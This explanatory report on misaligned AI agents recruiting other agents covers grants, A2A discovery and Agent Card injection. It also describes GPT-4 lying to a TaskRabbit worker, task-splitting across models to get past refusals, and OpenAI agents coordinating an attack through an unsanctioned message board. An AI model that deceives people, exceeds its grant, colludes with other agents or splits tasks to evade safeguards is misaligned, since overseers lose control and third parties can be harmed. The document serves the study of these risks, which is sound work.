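# Recruiting other agents as a way for a misaligned AI to gain capabilities

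## What it means for one AI agent to recruit another

An AI agent that lacks a skill, a budget or a password can sometimes gain the use of one by enlisting another agent that has it. This matters to AI safety because developers decide how far to trust a system partly by testing what it can do, and testing an agent alone can miss what it could do with help. The concern is greatest when the agent is pursuing a goal that the people responsible for it did not want. But agents also routinely and usefully delegate work to one another, and recruitment is hard to define mainly because it is hard to distinguish from ordinary delegation.

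### Agents, principals and grants

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends largely on its weights, the many numbers that developers adjust during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. The surrounding software gives the model the state of a task, the model outputs an action such as a web search or a command, and the software carries out the action and feeds back the result. This repeats until the task ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives "delegating tasks to other agents" as one example of what an AI agent does.

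An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. One agent can have several principals. Anthropic, for example, uses the word for itself, for the businesses that build products on its Claude models, and for the people who use those products.

An agent's grant is what its principal has given it to work with, such as tools, permissions, a budget and contacts. Bengio and colleagues distinguish access, the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world, from permissions, its authorisations to take particular actions. An agent with an internet connection has access to many things that nobody authorised it to use. The grant covers only what the principal authorised, so it is usually much smaller than the agent's access.

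A misaligned agent pursues ends, or uses means, that its principal did not want. An agent can therefore work hard at exactly the task its principal set and still be misaligned because of the methods it uses. These terms describe behaviour and don't imply that the agent is conscious or has wishes in the human sense.

### The four steps

An AI agent recruits another when it gets work or access from an agent that its principal has not allowed it to use in that way. The principal may never have allowed contact with the other agent, or may have allowed it only for a different purpose. The first agent is the recruiter and the second is the recruit. The recruit will often be a third-party agent, meaning one that answers to a different principal, but an agent can also recruit another from the same company if the company meant them to work separately.

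The recruiter first has to *find* a suitable agent, which means learning that it exists and what it can do. It then has to *engage* that agent by getting it to accept a request or act on an instruction. Next it *hands over the task*, with whatever files, explanations or credentials the work needs. Finally it has to *use the result*, which usually requires checking its quality. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that some results take much more effort to check than others: automated tests can often settle whether code works, while open-ended research requires a trusted worker or resource-intensive oversight. A recruiter that cannot do a task itself may also struggle to judge whether another agent has done it.

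Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as assigning responsibility and authority as well as dividing up a task. They recommend that an agent delegating part of a task pass on only the permissions that part requires, so that authority narrows with each delegation. In recruitment, by contrast, the recruiter starts with no authority over the recruit, and handing over a task can expand what the recruiter can bring about if the recruit holds permissions that the recruiter lacks.

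Suppose a local history society asks its agent to produce a Welsh edition of a walking leaflet. The society gives the agent access to its files, $20, and the use of a translation agent it subscribes to. The society's agent finds the translation agent in its list of contacts, sends it a request, which it accepts, gives it the English text and a list of place names, and checks the names in the translation before adding it to the leaflet. Although the society's agent has gone through all four steps, it has not recruited the translation agent, because the society had authorized each step.

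The leaflet also needs an old map, and the county archive keeps the only good scan behind a members' login. The archive runs an agent to answer members' queries. The society's agent finds this agent through a public web page and writes to ask for the scan, specifying the map and resolution. The archive's agent fetches the file with its own login, and the map goes into the leaflet. Nobody is hurt, and the society's secretary may well be delighted. But the grant allowed only one outside contact, which was not the archive's agent. The society's agent could read the public page under the grant, but it exceeded the grant when it sent the request. If it had asked the secretary first and the secretary had agreed, the grant would have expanded and the same exchange would have been ordinary delegation.

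Real principals seldom spell out a grant so precisely. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article, opens with an invented story in which a householder taps "Yes" when an agent offers to improve a slow internet connection. The agent launches seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, some of which consult a network-mapping service. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the house has been using a defence contractor's network through default passwords. The main agents still running all report that they stayed within the user's parameters. The householder had approved a better connection without specifying how the agent could get it. When a grant doesn't specify the means, the only available test is what the principal would have accepted if asked, and people will disagree about some cases.

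### What the recruiter gains

Most obviously, an agent can gain an ability it lacks by recruiting another. An agent that cannot process images might get a description from one that can, and an agent with only general knowledge of chemistry or law might consult a specialist.

The second possible gain is compute (the chips, software and infrastructure that AI systems run on) or the money to buy it. Every step a recruit takes uses processing time, and if the recruit is a third-party agent, a principal other than the recruiter's pays for that time. A recruiter with a nearly exhausted budget could therefore keep a task going at another party's expense, even if the recruit is no more skilled than the recruiter.

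Recruitment can also give an agent access to systems it could not enter directly, as the archive's login did for the history society. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes the same pattern in deliberate attacks. Outsiders normally cannot read a company's internal database or delete files on its servers, but the company's own agent often can, and attackers use that agent to get past the access controls. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with valid credentials misuses them on behalf of someone who has none.

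One recruit may supply all of these at once. The capability gain is the difference between what an agent achieves with recruits and what it achieves within its grant. If it completes three of ten tasks within its grant and five of ten with recruits, the gain is two tasks. The baseline must include any helpers the principal provided, or the benefits of ordinary teamwork would count as gains from recruitment.

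### Willing, deceived and hijacked recruits

A willing recruit takes on the work with a broadly accurate idea of who is asking and why, but it need not share the recruiter's aims. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from organisation theory the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They argue that current AI systems have a wide zone because they comply unless a request triggers a safety filter. An agent may therefore help a misaligned recruiter simply because the request looks like any other.

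A deceived recruit has a false picture of what it is helping to do. The recruiter may lie about its identity or purpose, or it may withhold its purpose and divide the job so that no single piece reveals it. Tomašev and colleagues note that harmful intent often becomes visible only when someone combines the results of the separate pieces, which makes it hard for an agent holding one piece to detect.

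A hijacked recruit follows instructions from someone else as though they carried its own principal's authority. This is usually done through prompt injection, in which someone places text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page or document. A deceived agent, by contrast, treats the recruiter's message as an outside request and agrees to it based on false information. An agent that obeys an order forged to look like it came from its principal is arguably both hijacked and deceived.

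### Sub-agents, copies and hired people

Many systems let an agent start and direct helpers, usually called sub-agents. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct up to 100 of them. However many sub-agents an agent directs, this is delegation if it stays within what the agent is permitted to do. The same message can be delegation or recruitment, depending on the setting. OpenAI means its agents to work in isolation in most of its training and evaluation, but in a fraction of cases it switches on features that let a model delegate to other agents. A request for help is normal use when those features are on, but it is recruitment between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face over what METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls an "unsanctioned" message board.

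Copies of the same agent are harder to classify. A copy has the same weights, so it adds capacity but no new skill, though it may hold different files or permissions. If the principal allows an agent to launch copies, they are sub-agents. If an agent copies its weights to other computers and runs there, that is self-replication, which requires no other agent's help. Copies can still recruit one another. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the original agent in their story and its seventeen copies are one agent or eighteen, and the answer may be difficult for questions of liability. Recruitment can be identified without answering that question. If two instances hold separate grants and one draws on the other's without permission, the first has recruited the second, even though their weights are identical.

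An agent can also hire a person, and the four steps still apply. The best-known case in the field involves an agent hiring a person, which is one reason to be careful about using it as evidence of how agents recruit each other.

### The TaskRabbit test

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, an outside group called ARC Evals (now METR) tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In one run, GPT-4 told a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, that it was not a robot. Vice reported that GPT-4 had "tricked, or actively deceived, a real human" to get a task done.

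*The TaskRabbit example*, which ARC Evals published after the test, shows how much of the episode came from the testers. In their prompt, they told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no working browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as it directed and reported back what the page showed.

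Within that arrangement, the model wrote the job description, offered $20, picked a worker and sent him the details, and he opened the account. Logging in then required another CAPTCHA. The model reasoned that it could delegate the puzzle to "another instance of myself". A researcher deleted that reasoning and wrote in a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to him, he solved one, and the site produced a second. He then asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was talking to a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. Nobody had prompted it to lie. The worker sent the second answer and the model gave him five stars and a 10% tip, but the CAPTCHA had timed out by the time the model submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the run.

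The test is good evidence that a 2023 model could engage a stranger, explain a task to him and deceive him when he became suspicious, but not that it would seek outside help on its own. The model was told to seek help and given money to do so, which means that hiring the worker was authorized. The worker was also a person, and the last step most likely failed because he was slow. The model turned to another AI only once, in a line that the researcher deleted. This was a bad idea, because a second instance would have been no better at reading images than the first. ARC Evals dropped this kind of help in its next study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), where humans stepped in only to get past the model's refusals.

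### Capability and propensity

The TaskRabbit test does not distinguish capability from propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. Either can determine an outcome. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with high communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which will do worse at persuasion than one would predict from its skills.

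Capability and propensity also need different measurements. In a standard model of capability, the more a system's ability exceeds a task's difficulty, the more likely it is to succeed. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so Romero and colleagues give each test item a lower and an upper bound, on a scale from −3 to +3, and a system should do well when its propensity falls between them. Asking for help plausibly works this way, since an agent that never asks will fail at tasks that need a colleague, and one that asks anyone it can reach will exceed its authority. Romero and colleagues cover 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, Machiavellianism and the need for power, but they have no separate scale for recruiting other agents.

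Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for an AI system to escape human control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives it the access and the opportunity. Recruitment makes an agent's capabilities depend partly on its deployment environment, because what it can do depends on which other agents are around it. Two agents with the same weights could achieve different things if one is in a closed test and the other is on a network full of well-connected assistants.

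An agent's propensity to recruit is a rate, so how often it recruits depends just as much on how many opportunities it has. An agent that recruits once in every ten thousand opportunities would probably not do so in a test of a few hundred runs, but it would do so about a hundred times in a million opportunities.

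## How an agent finds another agent and hands it work

An agent's opportunities to recruit other agents depend largely on how easily it can find them. It can always write to an address it finds on a web page, as the history society's agent did with the county archive. Since 2025, companies have also been building standard ways for agents to find one another and exchange work, so that developers don't have to write special code for every pair of agents. The main one is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a set of rules for messages between agents. Google released it in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026.

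### One exchange under A2A

Suppose the translation service in the walking-leaflet example uses A2A. It publishes an Agent Card, a short structured file describing what its agent does and how to reach it. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts fourteen possible fields in a version 1.0 card, eight of them compulsory: the agent's name, a description, its version, its skills, the interfaces other software can use to reach it, the optional protocol features it supports, its default input formats and its default output formats. The publisher can add its own name, the login methods it accepts and a digital signature. Each skill has a free-text description and can include sample requests.

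The card is at a fixed location on the service's web domain, so an agent that knows the domain can find it. An agent can also get the card from a registry, or its developer can give it the card's location in advance. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft internet standard, covers searches before a task begins and during one, when a need comes up. Searches during a task matter more for recruitment, because the principal may not have foreseen the need when it set the grant.

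The society's agent now puts the card's text into its language model's input, and the model decides whether the translation agent is suitable. A2A has no standard vocabulary for skills, so the model has little else to base its decision on.

Cards are usually public. According to the *Agent Card schema* from the software company Atlassian, anyone can fetch the card for its assistant, Rovo, without logging in. The address that accepts work normally requires a login, and the society's agent would present the credential from the society's subscription. But A2A makes authentication optional, so an operator can choose to take requests from anyone.

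The society's agent then sends a message containing the English text and the list of place names. The translation agent can reply at once or open a task with its own identifier. A task moves from "submitted" to "working", may pause for more information or authorisation, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The society's agent can track the task by checking from time to time, keeping a connection open, or giving an address for notifications. The translation agent returns the finished translation as an "artifact", the protocol's word for a task's output.

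The society's agent never sees the translation agent's model, tools, memory or plan. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), explains that the protocol deliberately treats the other agent as opaque. This protects trade secrets and lets very different systems work together, but it also means that the society's agent cannot tell whether the translation agent did the work itself or passed it to someone else.

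### What the protocol leaves to the operator

A2A requires an agent to check that a caller may perform each operation, such as viewing or cancelling a task, but each operator decides who may do what. A valid signature on an agent's card shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a particular key signed it, but the card could still advertise skills that the agent doesn't have. Ghumare points out that the client also has to decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

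For recruitment, the most important gap is that nothing in the core exchange establishes that the caller's own principal allowed it to delegate. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an article from a project that builds identity software for agents, notes that a request has no field naming the skill it is meant to use, so the receiving agent has to infer the skill from free text, and that a task carries no structured statement of its objective. The county archive's agent could therefore confirm that a request came from the history society's agent without being able to tell that the society had permitted only one outside contact.

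Version 1.0 has one mechanism that can bring in a person. An agent can pause a task to request authorisation, and if its client is working for another agent, the client can pass the request up the chain until somebody decides. But the agent doing the work pauses when it lacks authority, and the archive's agent already had a members' login, so it would have had no reason to stop. The protocol forbids agents to treat the pause itself as permission, but it doesn't define what permission covers once given, how long it lasts or how to revoke it.

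A card could also hijack the agent that is looking for help, because the card's text enters that agent's model and may contain a prompt injection. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe ten kinds of manipulation, ranging from explicit instructions to exaggerated performance claims. Among the cards they found online, they labelled only one malicious. It belonged to a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein and included, amid ordinary marketing copy, the claim that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for certain tools. This is an attempt to influence which agent gets the work, which is much milder than taking over another agent.

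### Agents and tools

A2A connects an agent to other agents, while the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects it to tools and data. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant manager's agent ordering an ingredient urgently. The agent uses MCP to read the restaurant's stock records and A2A to ask suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times. The stock system takes a defined input and returns a defined output, but a supplier's agent can ask questions, suggest a substitute and decide for itself how to fill the order.

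This difference affects how well a principal can enforce a grant. An MCP request includes the tool's name, so software can block the request if the tool isn't on a list of permitted tools. Software can't make this check on an A2A request, which has no tool name.

The two protocols overlap, however. Jones and Blount say that the same system may offer both interfaces, and that an agent's simpler skills could appear as MCP tools. A principal who approves a tool may therefore be unknowingly approving an agent.

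### Where agents meet in late 2026

Much of the documented use of A2A is between agents whose companies arranged the connection beforehand. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), which announces the protocol's move to a new industry body, describes how Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, hands long tasks to agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is integrating with phone assistants so that they can start messages and calls. A person typically starts the work in these cases. The announcement says that more than 150 organisations back A2A, but that figure doesn't measure how many tasks agents hand to each other.

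Agents inside a company can find one another through directories. A2A doesn't define a standard way to search a directory, so vendors have built their own tools. For example, Emergence AI's *Agent Registry* offers a searchable list with detailed access controls, and business platforms such as ServiceNow's let their agents discover each other. Outsiders can't easily tell how much work passes through these directories.

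The open web has far fewer agents to find. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. They judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one, Einstein's, malicious. The count probably understates the number of public agents, because a probe of main domains could miss cards like Atlassian's, which is on a subdomain and uses an older file name. Even so, an agent that tried domains at random would very rarely find a recruit.

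Registries and catalogues make it easier for an agent to find other agents. The A2A Registry, a public directory, lets anyone with a valid agent card add an agent in a single request. Its stated principle is "We trust the agent card". *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, from specification.website, describes a draft standard under which a domain would list all its agents and tools in one file for registries to collect.

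The largest public registry with detailed usage figures is ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and reviews on blockchains (shared public ledgers). It launched in January 2026 to help agents judge strangers before doing business with them. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only about 12,000 (7%) had both a valid registration file and a declared service. Some of those services may not work, so the number of usable agents could be lower.

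| Blockchain | Registered agents | With a valid file and a declared service | Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | Rated agents with no valid reviews once those are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Many of the registrations look mass-produced. Fewer than 99,000 agents had a usable description, and 77% of those used one of the 50 most common texts. The registry contains little evidence of whether any of these agents ever worked for another, because the work takes place off the blockchain.

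The reviews are no better a guide to which agents to trust. The simplest score is an average of all ratings, and the system accepts ratings of almost any size. If an agent has *n* ratings averaging *m*, one new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* moves the average to *t*. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulating a reputation at between about a quarter of a cent and 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain. The standard includes a warning against using the plain average, and users are meant to choose which reviewers to count, but the systems that would rate the reviewers don't exist yet.

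An agent that finds a suitable recruit may have to pay it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) covers x402, a system that lets an agent pay for a service as part of an ordinary web request. Google Cloud and PayPal are developing another system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), for agents that shop with merchants' agents. AP2 carries evidence that somebody authorised the purchase, so for purchases it provides part of what A2A lacks for delegation in general. AP2 would not help when the recruit works for free, as the archive's agent did.

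Agents can also meet on social sites. Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a site where AI agents post and comment and people are supposed only to watch. It soon reported about 1.5 million registered agents. In February the security company Wiz found an exposed database that linked those accounts to about 17,000 human owners. Wiz also found that the site couldn't check whether an account belonged to an AI, so a person could easily post as one. Conversations on Moltbook are therefore poor evidence of what agents do when left alone. The site may still help agents find each other, because an agent that reads it takes in strangers' posts, including any requests or prompt injections.

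These figures don't measure how many tasks one organisation's agents have handed to another's. They suggest, though, that in 2026 an AI recruiting other agents would have found more capable and better-connected ones inside a large company's systems than on the open web.

### Google DeepMind's proposal for an open market

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, the Google DeepMind paper from February 2026, proposes a way that delegation between strangers could work on a much larger scale. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries can keep up with the number of agents. They favour market hubs, where an agent advertises a task and others bid for it. The advertiser would first divide the task until somebody could verify each piece. It would check the bidders' skills through digital certificates, negotiate terms and fix them in an automated contract, with penalties for failure and an agreed way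 of monitoring the work.

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish an agent's reputation, which is its public record, from trust, which is a private judgement about whether that record is good enough for a particular job. They suggest building reputations from an unalterable ledger of completed tasks, from signed endorsements of specific skills, or from measures of how an agent carries out its tasks. Agents with better reputations would get more freedom and less supervision. The researchers acknowledge that an agent could inflate its ledger score by accepting only easy tasks. The ERC-8004 results point to a more basic problem, which is that an unalterable ledger preserves false reviews along with honest ones.

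The paper assigns responsibility along the chain of contracts. If agent A hires B and B hires C, B checks C's work, sends A a signed report, and answers to A for C's failures. Long chains could leave nobody clearly responsible, so the paper proposes "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and obtain new authority from the human principal.

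Under the proposal, a recruiter wouldn't have to search for suitable agents, because they would come to it with offers through a hub. But a firebreak in the right place would require the history society's agent, before it contacted the archive, to go back to the secretary or take on liability that the society probably never meant it to accept. The firebreak would work only on agents that use the market and can't get around its rules.

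### What vetting and verified identity can show

A company can let its agents contact only agents in a registry it has vetted. This reduces the number of potential recruits and gives the company a list to check contacts against. The restriction does little if the agents can also reach the open web or a shared file that others read. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents didn't need a registry because they had an improvised message board.

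Identity checks also limit agents' access to websites. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), a measurement study, found that between a fifth and a quarter of sites refused an AI agent that identified itself as one but admitted an Anthropic page-fetching program whose identity they could verify. Until most agents can prove who they are, they have a reason to hide that they are agents.

AGNTCY uses a badge, a signed credential that contains an agent's description or its whole Agent Card. Anyone can verify who issued a badge, even if they have never dealt with that organisation before. AGNTCY says that the badge establishes where an agent comes from, and that whether to trust the issuer is a separate decision. Its software also lets administrators specify which tools an agent may use and which uses need a person's approval. Permissions that apply to a single task and expire when it ends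 are still being designed.

A badge would be most useful against impostors, and it could help investigators find the responsible organisation after an incident. But a misaligned agent can have a genuine badge. The history society's agent was what it appeared to be when it wrote to the archive, and it was still exceeding the authority it had been granted.

Vetting a card's text has similar limits. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine language models as card inspectors on the 310 real cards. GPT-5.5 agreed best with the human reviewers, catching 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagging 14 of the 282 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 129 benign cards, so blocking every card it flagged would shut out nearly half of the legitimate agents. The models and the human reviewers judged only what the cards said, and nobody tested how the agents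 behaved. An attacker who breaks into a vetted provider also gains the trust the provider has earned.

These checks mostly concern the agent offering its services, but in recruitment the misaligned agent is often the one making the request. AGNTCY suggests an addition to A2A in which callers would state the operation they want, so that the receiving agent could refuse anything beyond it. The statement could only narrow what a caller was already allowed to do, so a caller couldn't use it to claim more authority. But it would cover only the task and not its purpose, so a request for one old map would look the same whatever the caller planned to do with it.

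## Gaining abilities by combining agents

Dividing a job among agents can hide its purpose. It can also let a group complete a task that every member would fail alone, if each part goes to the agent best at it.

### A simple model

Suppose the history society asks its agent to summarise a handwritten eighteenth-century deed. The agent has to find the right deed, transcribe the handwriting and write the summary, and the result is useful only if all three parts succeed. The following numbers are invented. The agent finds the deed 90% of the time, transcribes it correctly 10% of the time and writes a good summary 80% of the time. If the parts succeed or fail independently, its chance of completing the whole task is

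0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072, or about 7%.

If it recruits an agent that transcribes correctly 90% of the time, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, or about 65%. But the recruiter has to explain the job, and the recruit has to return a transcript that the recruiter can use. If this handover works 90% of the time, the chance falls to 0.648 × 0.9 = 0.583, or about 58%.

In general, let *p*ᵢ be the success rate on part *i* of whichever agent does it, and let *h* be the reliability of each of *k* handovers. The group's chance of success is

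*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ × *h*ᵏ.

Recruiting another agent for a part of a task helps when the recruit's success rate times *h* is higher than the recruiter's own rate on that part. In the example, that product is 81%, so an agent that could already transcribe correctly 85% of the time would do worse by asking a better transcriber for help. An agent gains the most when it is competent at most of a task and very bad at one part. The recruiter's success rate on the parts it does itself also limits the result. Even a perfect transcriber and a perfect handover would raise the overall success rate only to 72%.

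The formula treats each part's success rate as fixed, but an agent's rate can depend on what else it has to do. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026), Claude Opus 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell by about 7 percentage points when it received ten at once, although it had answered each correctly in three separate runs. Multiplying rates from separate tests can therefore overstate one agent's success rate on the whole job.

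Sometimes no member of a group has what it needs to do a task alone. *Raven* (2026) includes a proof in which the task is to report whether two random hidden bits differ. An agent that can read only one bit can do no better than guess. Two agents that can each read a different bit will always get it right, but so would a single agent that could read both. The gain here comes from access, so researchers have to give the lone agent comparable tools before they can credit a gain to teamwork.

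### Combining models that are each safe

An agent can have a low success rate because it lacks skill or because it refuses. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that testing models one at a time can therefore miss dangers that arise when models are combined. The paper considers an attacker with access to a frontier model, among the most capable then available, that refused harmful requests, and a weaker open model that usually complied but often did the job badly. Many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful part. The attacker gave the first part to the frontier model and the second to the weaker one, so the frontier model never produced anything harmful.

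In the manual version, a person decided in advance how to split the task. For example, the frontier model wrote an ordinary program and the weak model edited it to add a particular security flaw. Jones and colleagues tried this on 300 cases, pairing each of three Claude 3 models with each of five open models. They used the same approach for explicit images, where DALL-E 3 made an innocent picture and Stable Diffusion altered it.

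Some tasks have no obvious split, so in the automated version the weak model invented three harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the frontier model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples. Jones and colleagues tested this on 130 hacking scripts and on social media posts meant to turn simulated users against a politician. For the posts, combining models added about 5 points when the target was one user and 33 when the same posts had to work on two.

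| Task | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a planted flaw | Llama 2 70B: 3.3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 42.7% |
| Code with a planted flaw | Mistral 7B: 24.3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 49.7% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 2% | DALL-E 3: 0% | 30% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B: 10.8% | Claude 3 Opus: 1.5% | 21.5% |

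The researchers tested models alone with a single prompt, by having the same model do all the parts of the task, or both ways. Where they did both, the solo figure is the better result. Having one model do all the parts separates the benefit of combining models from the benefit of splitting the task. Splitting the task without adding a second model raised Llama 2 70B from 2% to 3.3% and lowered Mistral 7B from 24.3% to 17%, so most of the gain came from the second model.

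The weak model still had to be able to do its own part of the task. Llama 2 13B reached only 4% when it edited Opus's code, and Mixtral did slightly worse with help from the smallest Claude model than it did alone. GPT-4 graded the code and scripts, and a language model wrote the tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain. But grading errors can't easily explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

In both versions, a human attacker wanted the harmful result, chose the procedure and wrote the prompts. The weak model chose only the related tasks. These experiments therefore measure a gain in capability but provide no evidence about how likely an AI is to seek that gain on its own. The July 2026 incident is more relevant to that question. Jones and colleagues suggested extending the work by letting the weak model act as an agent that calls the strong one repeatedly, and by training it to get more out of the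 strong one.

### Repeating the result with newer models

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) repeated the attack on newer models, including GPT-5. The researchers used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, broke each question into innocent-looking pieces, sent them to the stronger model and worked out an answer from the replies. Asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time, because it nearly always refused. The two models together were right 45.3% of the time, and 50.6% after the researchers trained the small model to ask better questions. With o3, another OpenAI model, in place of GPT-5, that training raised accuracy from 52% to 68.8%.

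Part of this gain comes from how Brown and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only those that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs, so the weak model's solo score was bound to be low. This suits a test of whether help matters, but the gain is not an estimate for harmful questions in general. GPT-5 also answered only 48.3% of the pieces, so splitting the questions got past many of its refusals, but far from all.

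By training on another model's answers, a model can also gain abilities that it keeps after it stops consulting that model. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), researchers trained an open model on a frontier model's answers to harmless questions in fields close to a harmful one. The open model got better at the harmful tasks, and it improved more when the frontier model was stronger or the researchers used more answers.

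Splitting a task between agents can change behaviour even when every agent runs on the same model. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), GPT-5.4 completed 11.4% of the harmful tasks in a computer-use test when it worked alone and 15.9% when one instance delegated to another. The effect depended on the arrangement. In a separate test with a web browser, GPT-5.4 refused 93% of harmful tasks at the planning stage when it worked alone, 61% when a lead agent passed on its instructions in batches, and 100% when the lead passed them on step by step.

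### Teams and single agents with the same budget

Adding agents usually adds computing power, which can improve results without any teamwork. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) therefore compares a team with the best single agent on the same total computing budget. Each message counts toward the budget twice, because one agent writes it and another reads it. This is the right comparison for a company choosing how to build a system, but it can understate what a recruiter gains, because another principal may be paying for the recruit.

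*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of this kind. It covers single agents and four team designs on six sets of tasks, with nine models and matched budgets, for 260 combinations in all. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied widely by task. On financial research, a lead agent with helpers succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time, and the four team designs between 17% and 34.6%.

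The financial task was easier to divide among agents than the Minecraft task. In the financial task, one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third looked at operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. One agent could craft a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory, which added messages without reducing the work.

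Coordination overhead also grew faster than team size. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a team with a lead took 27.7, and a team whose helpers also talked among themselves took 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these data that implies about 157 turns for ten agents, although this extrapolates from small teams.

They also proposed a rule of thumb that a team tends to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and to hurt when the agent succeeds more often. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 further comparisons. The statistical evidence for the rule is weaker when the analysis accounts for there being only six sets of tasks. If the rule holds, it matters for recruitment because an agent has most reason to look for help with tasks it usually fails.

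*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on customer service, with a language model playing the customer. The team of agents had a lead that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other, and its success rate averaged 28 percentage points lower. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. Without a budget limit, it at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write).

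A design flaw probably made the team perform worse than it had to. The lead never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent deviated from about three quarters of the lead's orders to change records. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't rerun the full experiment with it. However, a recruiter would often have the same problem, since A2A also hides the recruit's tools.

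### Why a single agent often wins

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents and teams that had the same number of tokens for thinking, using questions that required several facts in sequence. The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, which allowed almost no reasoning.

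They explain this with a result from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can see, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. Since *M* comes entirely from *C*, it can't contain more information about the answer:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

Here *I* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. A summary can lose information but can't add any, so an ideal reader of *C* would never do worse than an ideal reader of *M*.

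The argument makes two assumptions that recruitment often breaks. The first is that the single agent makes full use of everything it sees, and Tran and Kiela found that teams can match a single agent that doesn't. The second is that the team starts with no information beyond *C*. A recruit with its own files has information that the recruiter never saw, and one running on a better model may draw conclusions from *C* that the recruiter would miss.

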